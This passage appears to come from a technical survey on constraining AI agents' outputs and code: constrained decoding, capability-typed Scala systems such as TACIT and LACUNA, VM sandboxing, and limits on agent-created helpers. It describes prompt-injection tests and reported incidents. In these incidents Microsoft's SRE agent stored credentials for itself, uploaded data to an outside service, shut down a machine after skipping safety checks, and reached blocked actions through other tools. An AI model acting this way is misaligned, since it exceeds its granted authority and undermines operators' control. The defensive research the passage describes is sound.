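These results don't transfer directly to refund forms. An animated algorithm needs loops and intermediate states, which were awkward to express in Huang's format, and the extra reasoning was greatest for algorithm tasks. A refund form needs only a few components and no loops. The models had also learned the format only from the prompt. Huang cites work on A2UI itself by Yingxiang Yang, Weihang Xiao and colleagues. In that work, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote valid messages for 3% of requests, and a 4-billion-parameter model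 did so for 62%. After training on a catalogue, a 4-billion-parameter model came close to the quality of a leading model. Catalogues may therefore suit small models well, but only after training.

The study also supports strict error handling. Huang's playback program caught some errors without reporting them, so five faulty animations initially counted as valid and their models got no chance to repair them. A later audit found the problem, and all five passed after repair. An app that silently drops invalid A2UI messages could hide failures in the same way.

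### Screens that other agents have to read

A customer may send an agent of their own to accept the refund. It might read the page's underlying structure instead of its appearance, so a button that is obvious to a person may be missing or nameless for the agent. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, presents a set of components and rules called Affora for screens that both can use. It has five design rules:

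- Keep controls, choices, current state and results permanently available.
- Make the underlying structure match what is visible.
- Don't hide necessary information behind hovering or expanding.
- Keep names and meanings the same from page to page.
- Leave colours, fonts and layout free, provided they don't contradict the meaning.

The second rule would catch the refund button with two labels. In Gao's first test, agents used 60 kinds of component. They completed 91% of tasks when the components were plain HTML and between 68% and 87% when they came from eight popular libraries. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the components' underlying names and roles raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Exposing their choices and state as well raised it to 90%.

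The rules helped only where a screen had a fault that they covered. In an online shop whose components were already sound, success stayed at 7 of 40 attempts. In a second shop, agents completed 9 of 117 attempts both before and after the published rules were applied, because the rules didn't cover a type of hidden selection button. Once Gao added a rule for it, success rose to 80 of 117. In another comparison, giving agents a separate instruction file worked about as well as Affora, with 60 successes in 60 attempts for each.

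Gao tested small and mid-sized models but no human users, so it isn't known whether the redesigned screens are also clearer to people. Affora's automatic checks can establish that a refund button has a name and that an agent can press it, but not that the name is accurate. An agent that relies on a misleading name will press the wrong button, as a person would.

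## Restricting output during generation with grammars, types and solvers

An app that receives an invalid A2UI message can drop it or report an error, but only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding removes tokens that would break a formal rule before the model can choose them, so any completed output obeys the rule.

### Choosing the next token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the output. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program pick less probable tokens more often. At zero, it always picks the most probable one.

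Constrained decoding adds a test to this loop, which checks whether the text could still grow into a valid output with the new token added. A program can test the whole vocabulary, set the probability of every failing token to zero and rescale the rest, which is called masking. Or it can draw a token, test only that one, and draw again if it fails. A given token is equally likely to be chosen under either method, but drawing first is much faster when the test is slow. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that a small model's first draw passed 99.4% of the time. When they tested the whole vocabulary instead, every task ran past its five-minute limit.

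An ordinary compiler can't check code during generation because it only works on complete programs. It reports an error for half a `refund` function even if the missing half would make it correct. Constrained decoding therefore needs a separate checker for unfinished text.

### Grammars

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid strings. The shop can derive one from the schema of its repaired `refund` tool. After the model writes the field name `currency`, the grammar allows only tokens that spell `EUR`. The model can't misspell a field, leave one out or put text where a number belongs.

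The same grammar can turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose a customer is owed 50 Swiss francs and the model is about to write `CHF`. Without the grammar, the call would fail validation and the agent would see an error message. With it, the model can write only `EUR`, so the call is valid and the customer may get 50 euros. *Generative Compilation* (2026) notes that constrained decoding filters out tokens silently and can influence only what follows. A schema for payments should therefore permit a value such as "other currency", which sends the case to an employee.

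A grammar prevents few of the errors that matter in program code. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, only 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, were syntax errors. The other 94% violated the rules of the type system, which determine what kinds of value an operation accepts.

### Types

Mündler and colleagues built a checker that enforces these rules on unfinished TypeScript. In one of their examples, the variable `num` holds a number, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. A grammar would accept `, 10)` next, which is what the model, CodeLlama 34B, wrote, but the program wouldn't compile because `parseInt` takes text. The type checker records the type of every name and searches for operations that turn a number into text. It finds `.toString()`, so it permits that continuation and rejects `, 10)`.

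They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. When models wrote programs from descriptions, compilation errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% relative to unconstrained generation. When models repaired programs that didn't compile, this share rose by 37%. The median time per program increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Some errors remained because, after the checker steered a model away from its first choice, the model could repeat itself until it ran out of tokens.

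The small gain in correctness is unsurprising, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In *TyFLow*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of CodeT5 writing a program to return the first odd number in a list. Its program used a variable that didn't exist, and when a type constraint was added, the result was well typed but still wrong. They argue that the model doesn't learn about types from having bad programs rejected, and may be left with a poor choice among the rest. In their system, the model builds a program by choosing typing rules, so each step also extends a proof that the program is well typed. This eliminated type errors and substantially increased the number of programs that passed all tests, but it requires a specially designed and trained model.

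### Safety properties that need a solver

Ordinary types don't guarantee that a divisor is never zero. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces properties of this kind in C, which leaves many safety checks to the programmer. One of its examples contains the line `*x = 16 / num`, which fails if `num` is zero or if `x` points to no memory because an earlier memory request failed. Whether the line is safe depends on what the program has already checked.

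AGDecode translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the parts not yet written. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to check whether any safe completion exists. The tests covered division by zero, the use of null pointers and the use of uninitialized variables. Agent-C instead applies a solver to the order of an agent's tool calls.

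A solver may also run out of time. In "conservative" mode, AGDecode then rejects the token, which keeps the guarantee but discards some valid programs. In "speculative" mode, it accepts the token and relies on a later query to check everything written so far.

Maghera and colleagues ran the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B, an old, small model, on 77 programming tasks, with a five-second limit per query.

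| Result of the query | Share of queries | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No safe completion exists | 39–46% | 0.001–0.002 seconds |
| A safe completion exists | 31–39% | 1.1–2.0 seconds |
| No answer in time | 22–25% | 5 seconds |

The ranges cover three temperature settings. Each delay is for a single token, so the delays add up quickly. Most timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, for example, the solver has to consider every expression that could begin with "i", but the query is easy once the statement is complete. Checking at the end of each statement, as Maghera and colleagues suggest, would therefore be more practical.

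The test system also couldn't replace tokens it had already accepted. If a later query showed that the accepted text was unsafe, any of several unverified tokens could have been the cause. Even when the system correctly rejected a token right away, the model could get stuck. A model that had started to write `arr[0]` without a check could still turn it into the check `arr == NULL`, but one that had started with `*`, the other way to access a pointer, almost never recovered. The paper shows that AGDecode blocks particular unsafe tokens, but it gives no success rate for the 77 tasks, so it doesn't establish how many usable programs the method produces.

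### How masking distorts the choice

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rule forbids A. Masking removes A and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. Suppose also that a model continuing without restrictions would end with a valid output 10% of the time after B and 90% of the time after C.

| | B | C |
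|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a free continuation is valid | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of this token and a valid output | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Probability after masking | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Correct conditional probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last row shows what you would get by generating many complete outputs without a constraint and discarding the invalid ones. Masking reverses the preference because it checks that a valid continuation exists after B, but not how likely the model is to write one.

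Formally, let P(s) be the model's probability for a complete output s, and let c(s) be 1 if s is valid and 0 otherwise. The target, as *AdapTrack* (2025) states it, is

P(s | c) ∝ P(s) · c(s).

Conditioning a model's distribution on validity removes invalid outputs and leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid ones unchanged. Masking invalid tokens at each step can change that ratio a great deal. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must consist entirely of zeros. Of the 17 valid strings, 16 start with 1 and the other is 00000. If the model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17 after conditioning. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and the remaining digits must then be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

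Discarding invalid outputs would avoid the distortion, but in the example with A, B and C only 12% of unconstrained outputs are valid, so getting a valid one would take more than eight attempts on average. Correcting each token's probability directly would require summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. GrammarRL instead trains the model with the grammar applied and rewards complete outputs, so the model adapts to the constraint. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses a random search that gradually approaches the correct distribution. These methods matter most when a model would rarely choose permitted tokens on its own. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion accumulates over such steps and that a mask causes none if it removes no tokens.

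A distorted choice can still be better than an unrestricted one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this for a question with one correct answer, Y*. Let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to Y*. Masking changes the probability of the correct answer to

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so masking can't lower the probability. In the example above, suppose that only one valid output starts with C, that it is the correct answer, and that one more step completes it. Its probability is 0.09 without a constraint. Masking raises this to 0.09 / (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.25, while the ideal method would raise it to 0.75.

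The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same, but either assumption can fail in practice.

### When the constraint forbids correct programs

A checker for unfinished code often covers only part of a language. The TypeScript checker by Mündler and colleagues doesn't support imports, types that programmers define themselves, or "forward references", which are uses of a function before the place where the program defines it. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied what such gaps do. They compare three sets of programs:

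- The model language M contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write.
- The target language T contains the programs that are actually valid, such as all valid TypeScript.
- The constrained language C contains the programs that the checker permits.

They define alignment as the share of programs in any of these sets that belong to all of them:

|M ∩ C ∩ T| / |M ∪ C ∪ T|.

Ideally, C equals T. If C is smaller than T, the checker can block a valid program the model was likely to write and push the model towards one it would otherwise rarely produce. Biagiola and colleagues call this incompleteness bias.

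They used the same checker, the same six models and the same two benchmarks as Mündler and colleagues, and ran each configuration ten times. These are the results for HumanEval at temperature 0.1:

| Model | Passed tests, free | Passed tests, constrained | Compiled, free | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
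| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Programs generated without the constraint passed significantly more tests in 22 of 24 comparisons across both benchmarks and three temperatures, and the other two comparisons showed no significant difference. For four of the six models in the table, the constraint even reduced the share of programs that compiled. The guarantee applies only to programs the model finishes, and constrained runs more often hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

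One task asked for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n. Without constraints, a model wrote a call to `isPalindrome` and defined the function further down, which is valid TypeScript. The checker doesn't support forward references, so it blocked the name after `is`. The model instead completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number, and then defined a helper function that the program never called. The program compiled but was wrong. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without constraints, the checker would have rejected 982, or 23%.

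Biagiola and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by training two models to write programs that the checker accepts. With the constraint on, Qwen-2.5-32B improved from 72.3% to 77.6% on HumanEval, but free generation still reached 82.0%. For Gemma-2-2B, constrained and free generation became equivalent, mainly because free generation fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training reward depended only on whether the checker accepted a program, so it could also favour wrong programs that passed the check. The training tasks came from the same benchmarks as the evaluation, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks.

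A second experiment removed the gaps by using TOML, a simple format for configuration files (with lines such as `name = "shop"`) whose complete grammar is small enough to enforce. Biagiola and colleagues tested this grammar and several versions that each lacked one feature, and counted the files that matched the reference exactly. They also added a seventh, more recent model, Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B.

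| Model | Free | Complete grammar | No space before `=` | No optional spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% | 15.7% |

With the complete grammar, the smallest model improved by 54% in relative terms and Qwen-2.5-32B by 2.5%. The newest model didn't improve, since it already made almost no syntax errors. But it was affected most when the grammar forbade the space before the equals sign, losing 97% of its correct files. Most of those runs hit the 60-second limit, so a longer limit might have saved some of them. Forbidding comments or a shorthand for nested names did no harm. The damage therefore depends less on how many features a constraint forbids than on whether the model habitually uses them. A team can estimate the damage by running its checker on programs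 the model wrote without constraints.

### Why two studies of one checker disagree

Mündler and colleagues reported that the type constraint raised Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score from 79.6% to 81.8%. In the later study, the same constraint lowered the score from 82.3% to 72.3%. The results differ mainly because the two teams used the checker differently.

Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript, so they first let the model write without the constraint and kept every program that compiled. They used the constraint only to regenerate programs that didn't compile, so it couldn't damage a program that already worked. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program from the start, including those that would have been correct without it.

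Both results are credible, and together they support using an incomplete constraint only as a fallback. The 2025 figures may somewhat overstate the constraint's benefit, because failed programs got a second attempt under it. A fairer test would also give unconstrained generation a second attempt.

The evidence on code comes mostly from small models released in 2023 and 2024. Developers often can't repeat these experiments on the strongest current models, because token filtering requires the model's probabilities and providers of closed models generally don't share them. These providers can offer constraints themselves, and several do so for JSON schemas. For types, *Generative Compilation* proposes filling the unwritten parts of a program with placeholders so that an ordinary compiler can read it, then returning any errors to the model while it is still writing. Unlike a mask, the error messages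 show the model what is wrong. This approach also avoids rebuilding the compiler's rules in a separate checker, which is a large task for a language like Rust, whose compiler has more than 600,000 lines of relevant code.

### Keeping the format out of the reasoning

Engineers have long suspected that models reason less well when they have to answer in a strict format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated two possible causes. The prompt's request for a format may distract the model before any masking, and the mask then restricts which tokens the model can generate. The researchers gave ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without masking.

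For the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Better control of the mask could therefore recover only a minor part of the loss. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt didn't solve the problem either.

The request barely lowered the scores of three newer closed models, and some scores rose. With masking for JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.4 to 3.0 points higher than with free answers, depending on the subject. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with JSON on average, but masking for XML cut its mathematics score by 59.4 points. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model. A constraint that works well for one format may fail for another, even on the same model.

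*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) proposes that models differ because a format uses up some of a model's capacity, which hurts only if the task leaves little to spare. In its experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, while a Claude Haiku model lost 36 points. The paper warns that strong models may seem unaffected only because the tests are easy for them. Lee and colleagues' contrasting results for Haiku suggest that the loss depends heavily on the task and the set-up, so a developer can't predict it from the model alone.

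In both studies, the remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary language and impose the format afterwards. The quality score of texts by the open model Qwen3-32B fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 points when it wrote freely and converted the text in a second step. In *Capacity, Not Format*, delaying the structure recovered 80–87% of the lost accuracy for models with little capacity to spare.

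Nguyen and colleagues tested whether masking still reduces accuracy when the reasoning is unconstrained. The task was to join the last letters of several names. One model worked out the answer in ordinary language, and a second extracted it from that text, with or without a constraint. Both versions used the same reasoning, so only the extraction differed. The constraint raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 60.7% to 66.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, in line with the proof. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so the gain for leading models is probably smaller. The proof doesn't extend to constraints on the reasoning itself, which can help or hurt depending on which lines of thought they exclude.

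For `refund`, the agent could first work out in plain language whether a refund is due and how much, and then write the call under the schema's grammar. This uses extra tokens, as reasoning before a short declarative answer did in Huang's animation tests. The model also has to convert euros to cents between the two steps, and the grammar can't check the conversion.

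## Limiting what generated code is authorised to do

Type-constrained decoding can help generated code compile, but code that compiles can still send a customer's bank details to a stranger. Suppose the shop's agent writes a helper that takes an order number and returns the refund due in cents. One version only reads the order and calculates the refund, while another also sends the order to an outside server. Both have the type `String => Int` (text in, whole number out), because an ordinary type describes the kind of data a function takes and returns but doesn't restrict which files or networks it may access.

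### Permission as a value in the program

In most languages, any piece of code can open a file or a network connection by calling the standard library. An object-capability language removes this general access. To perform an effect, code must hold a particular value, called a capability, and it can't make one up. In the programming language Scala, the helper could look like this:

```scala
val refundDue: OrderReader^ -> Int =
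  order => order.paidCents() - order.keptCents()
```

Here `order` is a capability to read one order. The function has no network capability, so its code cannot send data anywhere.

Capabilities date from the 1960s, but most systems that use them check them only while a program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, to have the compiler track them before the program runs. The `^` in the example marks a value that the compiler tracks, and the plain arrow `->` declares that the function retains no capability of its own. If the agent adds a line that uses a network connection `net`, the compiler infers the type `OrderReader^ ->{net} Int`, where the braces list what the function retains. This type doesn't match the declared one, so the program doesn't compile.

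Capture checking also limits how long a permission lasts. A program can open a folder for one block of code and close it afterwards. Without capture checking, the block could return a function that tries to read a file from the folder later. With it, the function's type must list the folder's capability, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the code.

### What safe mode forbids

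Scala has features that let programmers overrule the type checker. These are useful to people who know what they are doing, but an agent could use them to hide a capability. Odersky and colleagues therefore compile generated code in "safe mode", which imposes six restrictions.

| Restriction | What code could do without it |
|---|---|
| No unchecked type casts or pattern matches | Relabel a function that uses the network as one that doesn't |
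| Nothing from Scala's module of unsafe capability operations | Switch off the tracking of a capability |
| No annotations that suppress checks | Get past a check that would have failed |
| No reflection (finding and calling code by name at run time) | Call functions that the checker never examined |
| Capture checking and strict handling of missing values, with all changes to variables tracked | Pass data out of a function through a shared variable |
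| Only those global objects and functions that are themselves safe | Open a file through an ordinary library call |

Safe mode still allows exceptions, because errors such as division by zero can occur almost anywhere. An exception could carry private data out of a function, so the system catches it at run time and turns it into an ordinary value.

### From generated text to a running program

The system, called TACIT, is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. It handles a piece of code as follows:

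1. The agent sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call.
2. The server compiles the code in safe mode. If this fails, nothing runs, and the agent receives the compiler's error messages and can try again.
3. If the code compiles, the server runs it in an interactive session, which can keep variables from one call to the next.
4. The code reaches files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library. For example, `requestFileSystem("/orders")` opens one folder for one block of code, and the library checks at run time that each path lies inside it.
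5. The server returns the printed output to the agent.

In the published interface, the agent's own code specifies which folder or network hosts it will access. An organisation that wants firm limits would therefore have to build them into the library.

### Working on data the agent can't see

Limits on access don't prevent every leak. An agent may have legitimate reasons to read a private contract and to call a model in the cloud, but doing both can send the contract to the cloud provider.

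TACIT therefore puts the contents of designated files in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`. The agent's code can process the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method. This function must be pure, meaning it holds no capabilities, so it can't print, write a file or send a message. The result is also wrapped. If the agent prints it, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel.

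For tasks that need a language model, the agent can pass wrapped text to a second, trusted model that runs locally. The shop's agent could have this model summarise a customer's complaint and save the summary to a protected file without seeing the complaint.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't learn the result. If the complaint determines whether a refund is due, the agent can't read the answer and choose its next step, so pure code, the trusted model or a person has to make that decision.

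### TACIT's results

Odersky and colleagues tested for leaks in a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. They also made 11 malicious requests, for example by asking for all the keys in the folder or posing as an administrator. They ran each trial with and without the wrapper.

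| Model and trials | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

Sonnet resisted all the injections without help, so for this model the wrapper made a difference in only two trials. The wrapper's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on how well a developer trained the model. It also didn't prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artefact, since it often ran out of time or turns.

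A second test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides injections in the results of banking, travel, messaging and office tools. Of 1,926 attacks on two models, one succeeded by the benchmark's count. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that named the attacker's hotel. The instructions for these runs appear to allow side effects inside `map`, so much of the protection may have come from keeping the injected text out of the agent's context.

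Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT completes a share of AgentDojo tasks comparable with that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. This overstates TACIT's performance with o4-mini-high, where it did worse than CaMeL in all four domains and completed 53% of office tasks, compared with CaMeL's 81%. The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro were mixed.

To test whether writing typed code reduces performance, the researchers compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The success rate was 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT across three models and two domains. The models needed to retry at most 8% of their code snippets. MiniMax solved 125 of 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite with TACIT and 130 without it.

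These comparisons show that models can write typed Scala. But the customer-service test provides little evidence about the drawbacks of having few permissions, because its published functions, such as `cancelReservation(reservationId: String)`, don't require any capability.

### A typed hole for each step

TACIT checks the code that an agent sends to a tool. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the model call inside the program itself. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a value of type `T`. This is a typed hole, a gap in the code with a fixed type. When the program reaches it, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there.

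The generated code can use only the names that are visible at the hole, so with capture checking and safe mode on, these names make up its permission set. The shop could use two holes for a refund:

```scala
val decision: Decision = agent("Is a refund due? How much?")
```

At this hole, `order` is visible but `payments` isn't, so the model's code can read the order but can't move money, even if a note in the order contains an instruction to do so. A later hole, where `payments` is visible, carries out the decision. The separation isn't perfect, because the model might still follow the note and return a decision to refund 5,000 euros.

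The compiler accepts or rejects each filling as a whole. In one of the paper's examples, the generated code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. An untyped language might change the balance before detecting the mistake. LACUNA never runs the code, so the balance stays at 100. This protects only against errors that the compiler can find, so if well-typed code pays a customer and then crashes, the payment is not reversed.

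Zhao and colleagues report that the checker passed all of its test cases, about 400 in total. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the best of three models answered 27.1% correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of its code. The paper includes a conventional agent for comparison on τ²-bench but not on BrowseComp-Plus. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system solved in the two τ²-bench domains that both used.

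| System and model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, typed Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.0 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 43.9 |

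Across all four domains, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is substantial, although the paper calls the results "on par". Unlike ordinary tool calling, LACUNA requires the generated code to manage the conversation as well as call the tools. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code in the retail domain, and rejections reached 89% for Gemini Flash-Lite in the telecom domain. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning and ran each task once, so a stronger set-up might narrow the gap.

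### What the guarantee rests on

These limits depend on the compiler being correct. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs for the type system underlying capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a further proof would be needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees.

The libraries also have to be correct. A programmer can mark a module as safe even if it uses forbidden features internally, for example to save time by reusing earlier results, and the compiler accepts the mark without verifying it. If someone gave this mark to a logging function that sends its messages over the network, generated code could leak data through it. TACIT also relies on its local model not retaining any text after processing it.

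Someone also has to label the data, because the wrapper covers only files in designated folders. It wouldn't protect a password that an employee had left in an ordinary file.

Information can still leak through channels that the type system doesn't cover. For example, code that processes a secret could take longer if the secret begins with a certain digit, and the delay would reveal that digit. External programs are a bigger gap, since the compiler can't check what they do. TACIT can only restrict which ones the agent may start.

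Even if all of this holds, code can misuse a permission it has been granted, for instance by paying a customer the wrong sum. Attackers can exploit this too. In LACUNA's version of the AgentDojo test, 7 of 949 injections succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 of 949 against o4-mini-high. Zhao and colleagues note that the protection depends on how narrowly a developer sets the permissions at each hole.

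The shop could reduce this risk by replacing `payments` with a narrower capability that lets the generated code call only the repaired `refund` tool, for only one order. The agent would then have little to misuse, but the shop's developers would have to write and check this capability themselves.

### Isolation in a virtual machine

An organisation can also confine the whole program without restricting the language. A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. A virtual machine goes further and gives the program what looks like its own computer. Both work with any language and with external programs.

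A Microsoft engineering post describes an early design of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent's code ran on the same machine as the software that controlled it. When the agent's GitHub access token expired, the agent read the login procedure in that software's source code, got a researcher to complete the login, and stored the new tokens for itself. In another case, it had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free online text-recognition service.

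Each agent now runs its code in a small virtual machine, while the controlling software stays outside. The machine's network blocks every destination that isn't expressly allowed. Credentials also stay outside the machine, so the agent can use them without possessing them. A program such as `git` receives a meaningless single-use placeholder, and a proxy at the boundary swaps it for the real credential if the request is for the approved operation and destination.

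This kind of isolation would have stopped the upload, but it can't track data inside the machine. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private contract and to contact a cloud model. From outside, the sandbox can detect the file access and the connection, both of which are permitted, but not whether the message contains the contract's text. TACIT's compiler can detect that if the file is labelled.

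Neither method would have prevented another of Microsoft's incidents, in which an agent wrongly used authority it had been given. Its instructions were to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent drew on a similar case in its memory and shut the machine down anyway. Microsoft now requires human approval for every change in production and blocks deletions, which is safe but gives up much of the benefit of automation. The company is developing a separate monitor that would let low-risk changes through.

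Microsoft's post contains no measurements and reports that the agent could sometimes reach a blocked action through a different tool. Odersky and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, since a sandbox can limit the damage from external programs and from errors in the language's runtime. For a team whose agents write Python and run ordinary commands, isolation is probably the more practical first step.

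### Tools and agents created at run time

If an agent could give a new tool more authority than it has itself, it could escape any of these limits by writing one. Song therefore proposes that tools and agents created at run time start with no privileges. Writing database code doesn't grant the password to the database, and creating an agent doesn't entitle it to run beyond the current task. Software outside the model then decides what the new tool or agent may do, within this limit:

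A(child) ⊆ A(parent) ∩ A(caller)

A stands for the set of permitted actions, and the caller is the person or program that made the original request. Both sets on the right are necessary. Suppose a trainee at the shop may look up orders but not pay refunds, while the support agent may do both. If the parent's authority were the only limit, the trainee could ask the agent to create a helper that pays a refund. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) addresses it by making it impossible to write a policy that widens a child's authority. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) shows by induction that if no single step widens authority, no chain of steps can.

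Odersky and colleagues expect the compiler to enforce the same limit for agents that create other agents, but they haven't tested this. LACUNA meets only half of the rule by default. Code at a nested hole can use everything visible at the outer one, so it starts with its parent's full permissions. To give the nested code fewer permissions, the developer has to put the call in a separate function and pass in only what that code needs.

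Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, applies the rule to agents that keep acquiring tools. His system separates the actions an agent can request from the actions it may carry out. When an agent registers a tool it has written, it can request more actions but gains no new permission to carry them out. Each time the tool tries to open a file, for example, the system checks the agent's capabilities, the limits of the current task and the remaining budget, and asks a person for approval if a rule requires it. An agent does get access to objects it creates. In 33 test tasks, Zhang counted 0 unauthorised effects out of 119 and 0 wrongful refusals out of 119. The sample is small, and he doesn't claim that the system isolates code as strongly as an operating system's kernel would.

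An agent can also keep authority after the reason for granting it has ended. For example, the shop might withdraw an agent's right to pay refunds after the agent has passed that right to a helper. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent that passes on authority signs a record of what it granted. Before an action, the system checks every record back to the original grant and blocks the action if anyone in the chain has lost the right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of helpers that keep running unnoticed after an operator has stopped the agent that created them, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

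Limiting a helper agent's access restricts what it can obtain from the system but not what its parent agent can tell it, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out. A helper that can't open the customer file may still receive the bank details in a message and, if it has network access, send them on. Zhang's system labels data and keeps the labels on messages between agents, so that a helper can't be used to strip the protection from private data.

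The rule also makes agents somewhat less capable. A support agent without payment rights can't create a working refund specialist, however good the code is. Someone with the authority to pay refunds has to grant that right separately.

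## Checking generated plans and workflows before they run

An agent that is authorized to pay refunds can still pay one too early. Suppose the shop's agent writes its own refund workflow, which looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, and then either pays or hands the case to an employee. To save time, the agent also adds a shortcut for regular customers that goes directly from the order lookup to the payment. If one case in a hundred takes the shortcut, 50 random test cases have a 60% chance of missing it, but a checker can find it without running any cases.

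### Finding a forbidden path

The checker first turns the workflow into a graph. Each step becomes a node, and each permitted move between steps becomes an edge:

- `lookup` leads to `check` or `pay`.
- `check` leads to `pay` or `handover`.
- `pay` leads to `end`.
- `handover` leads to `end`.

The rule is that an identity check must come before any payment. The checker translates this rule into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur. It starts in the state "unchecked". The step `check` moves it to "checked", where it stays. If `pay` occurs while it is still "unchecked", it moves to "violation".

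The checker then follows the graph and the automaton together:

| Path so far | State of the automaton | Next action of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup` | Unchecked | Put `check` and `pay` on the list of steps to explore |
| `lookup → check` | Checked | Add `pay` and `handover` to the list |
| `lookup → pay` | Violation | Stop and return this path |

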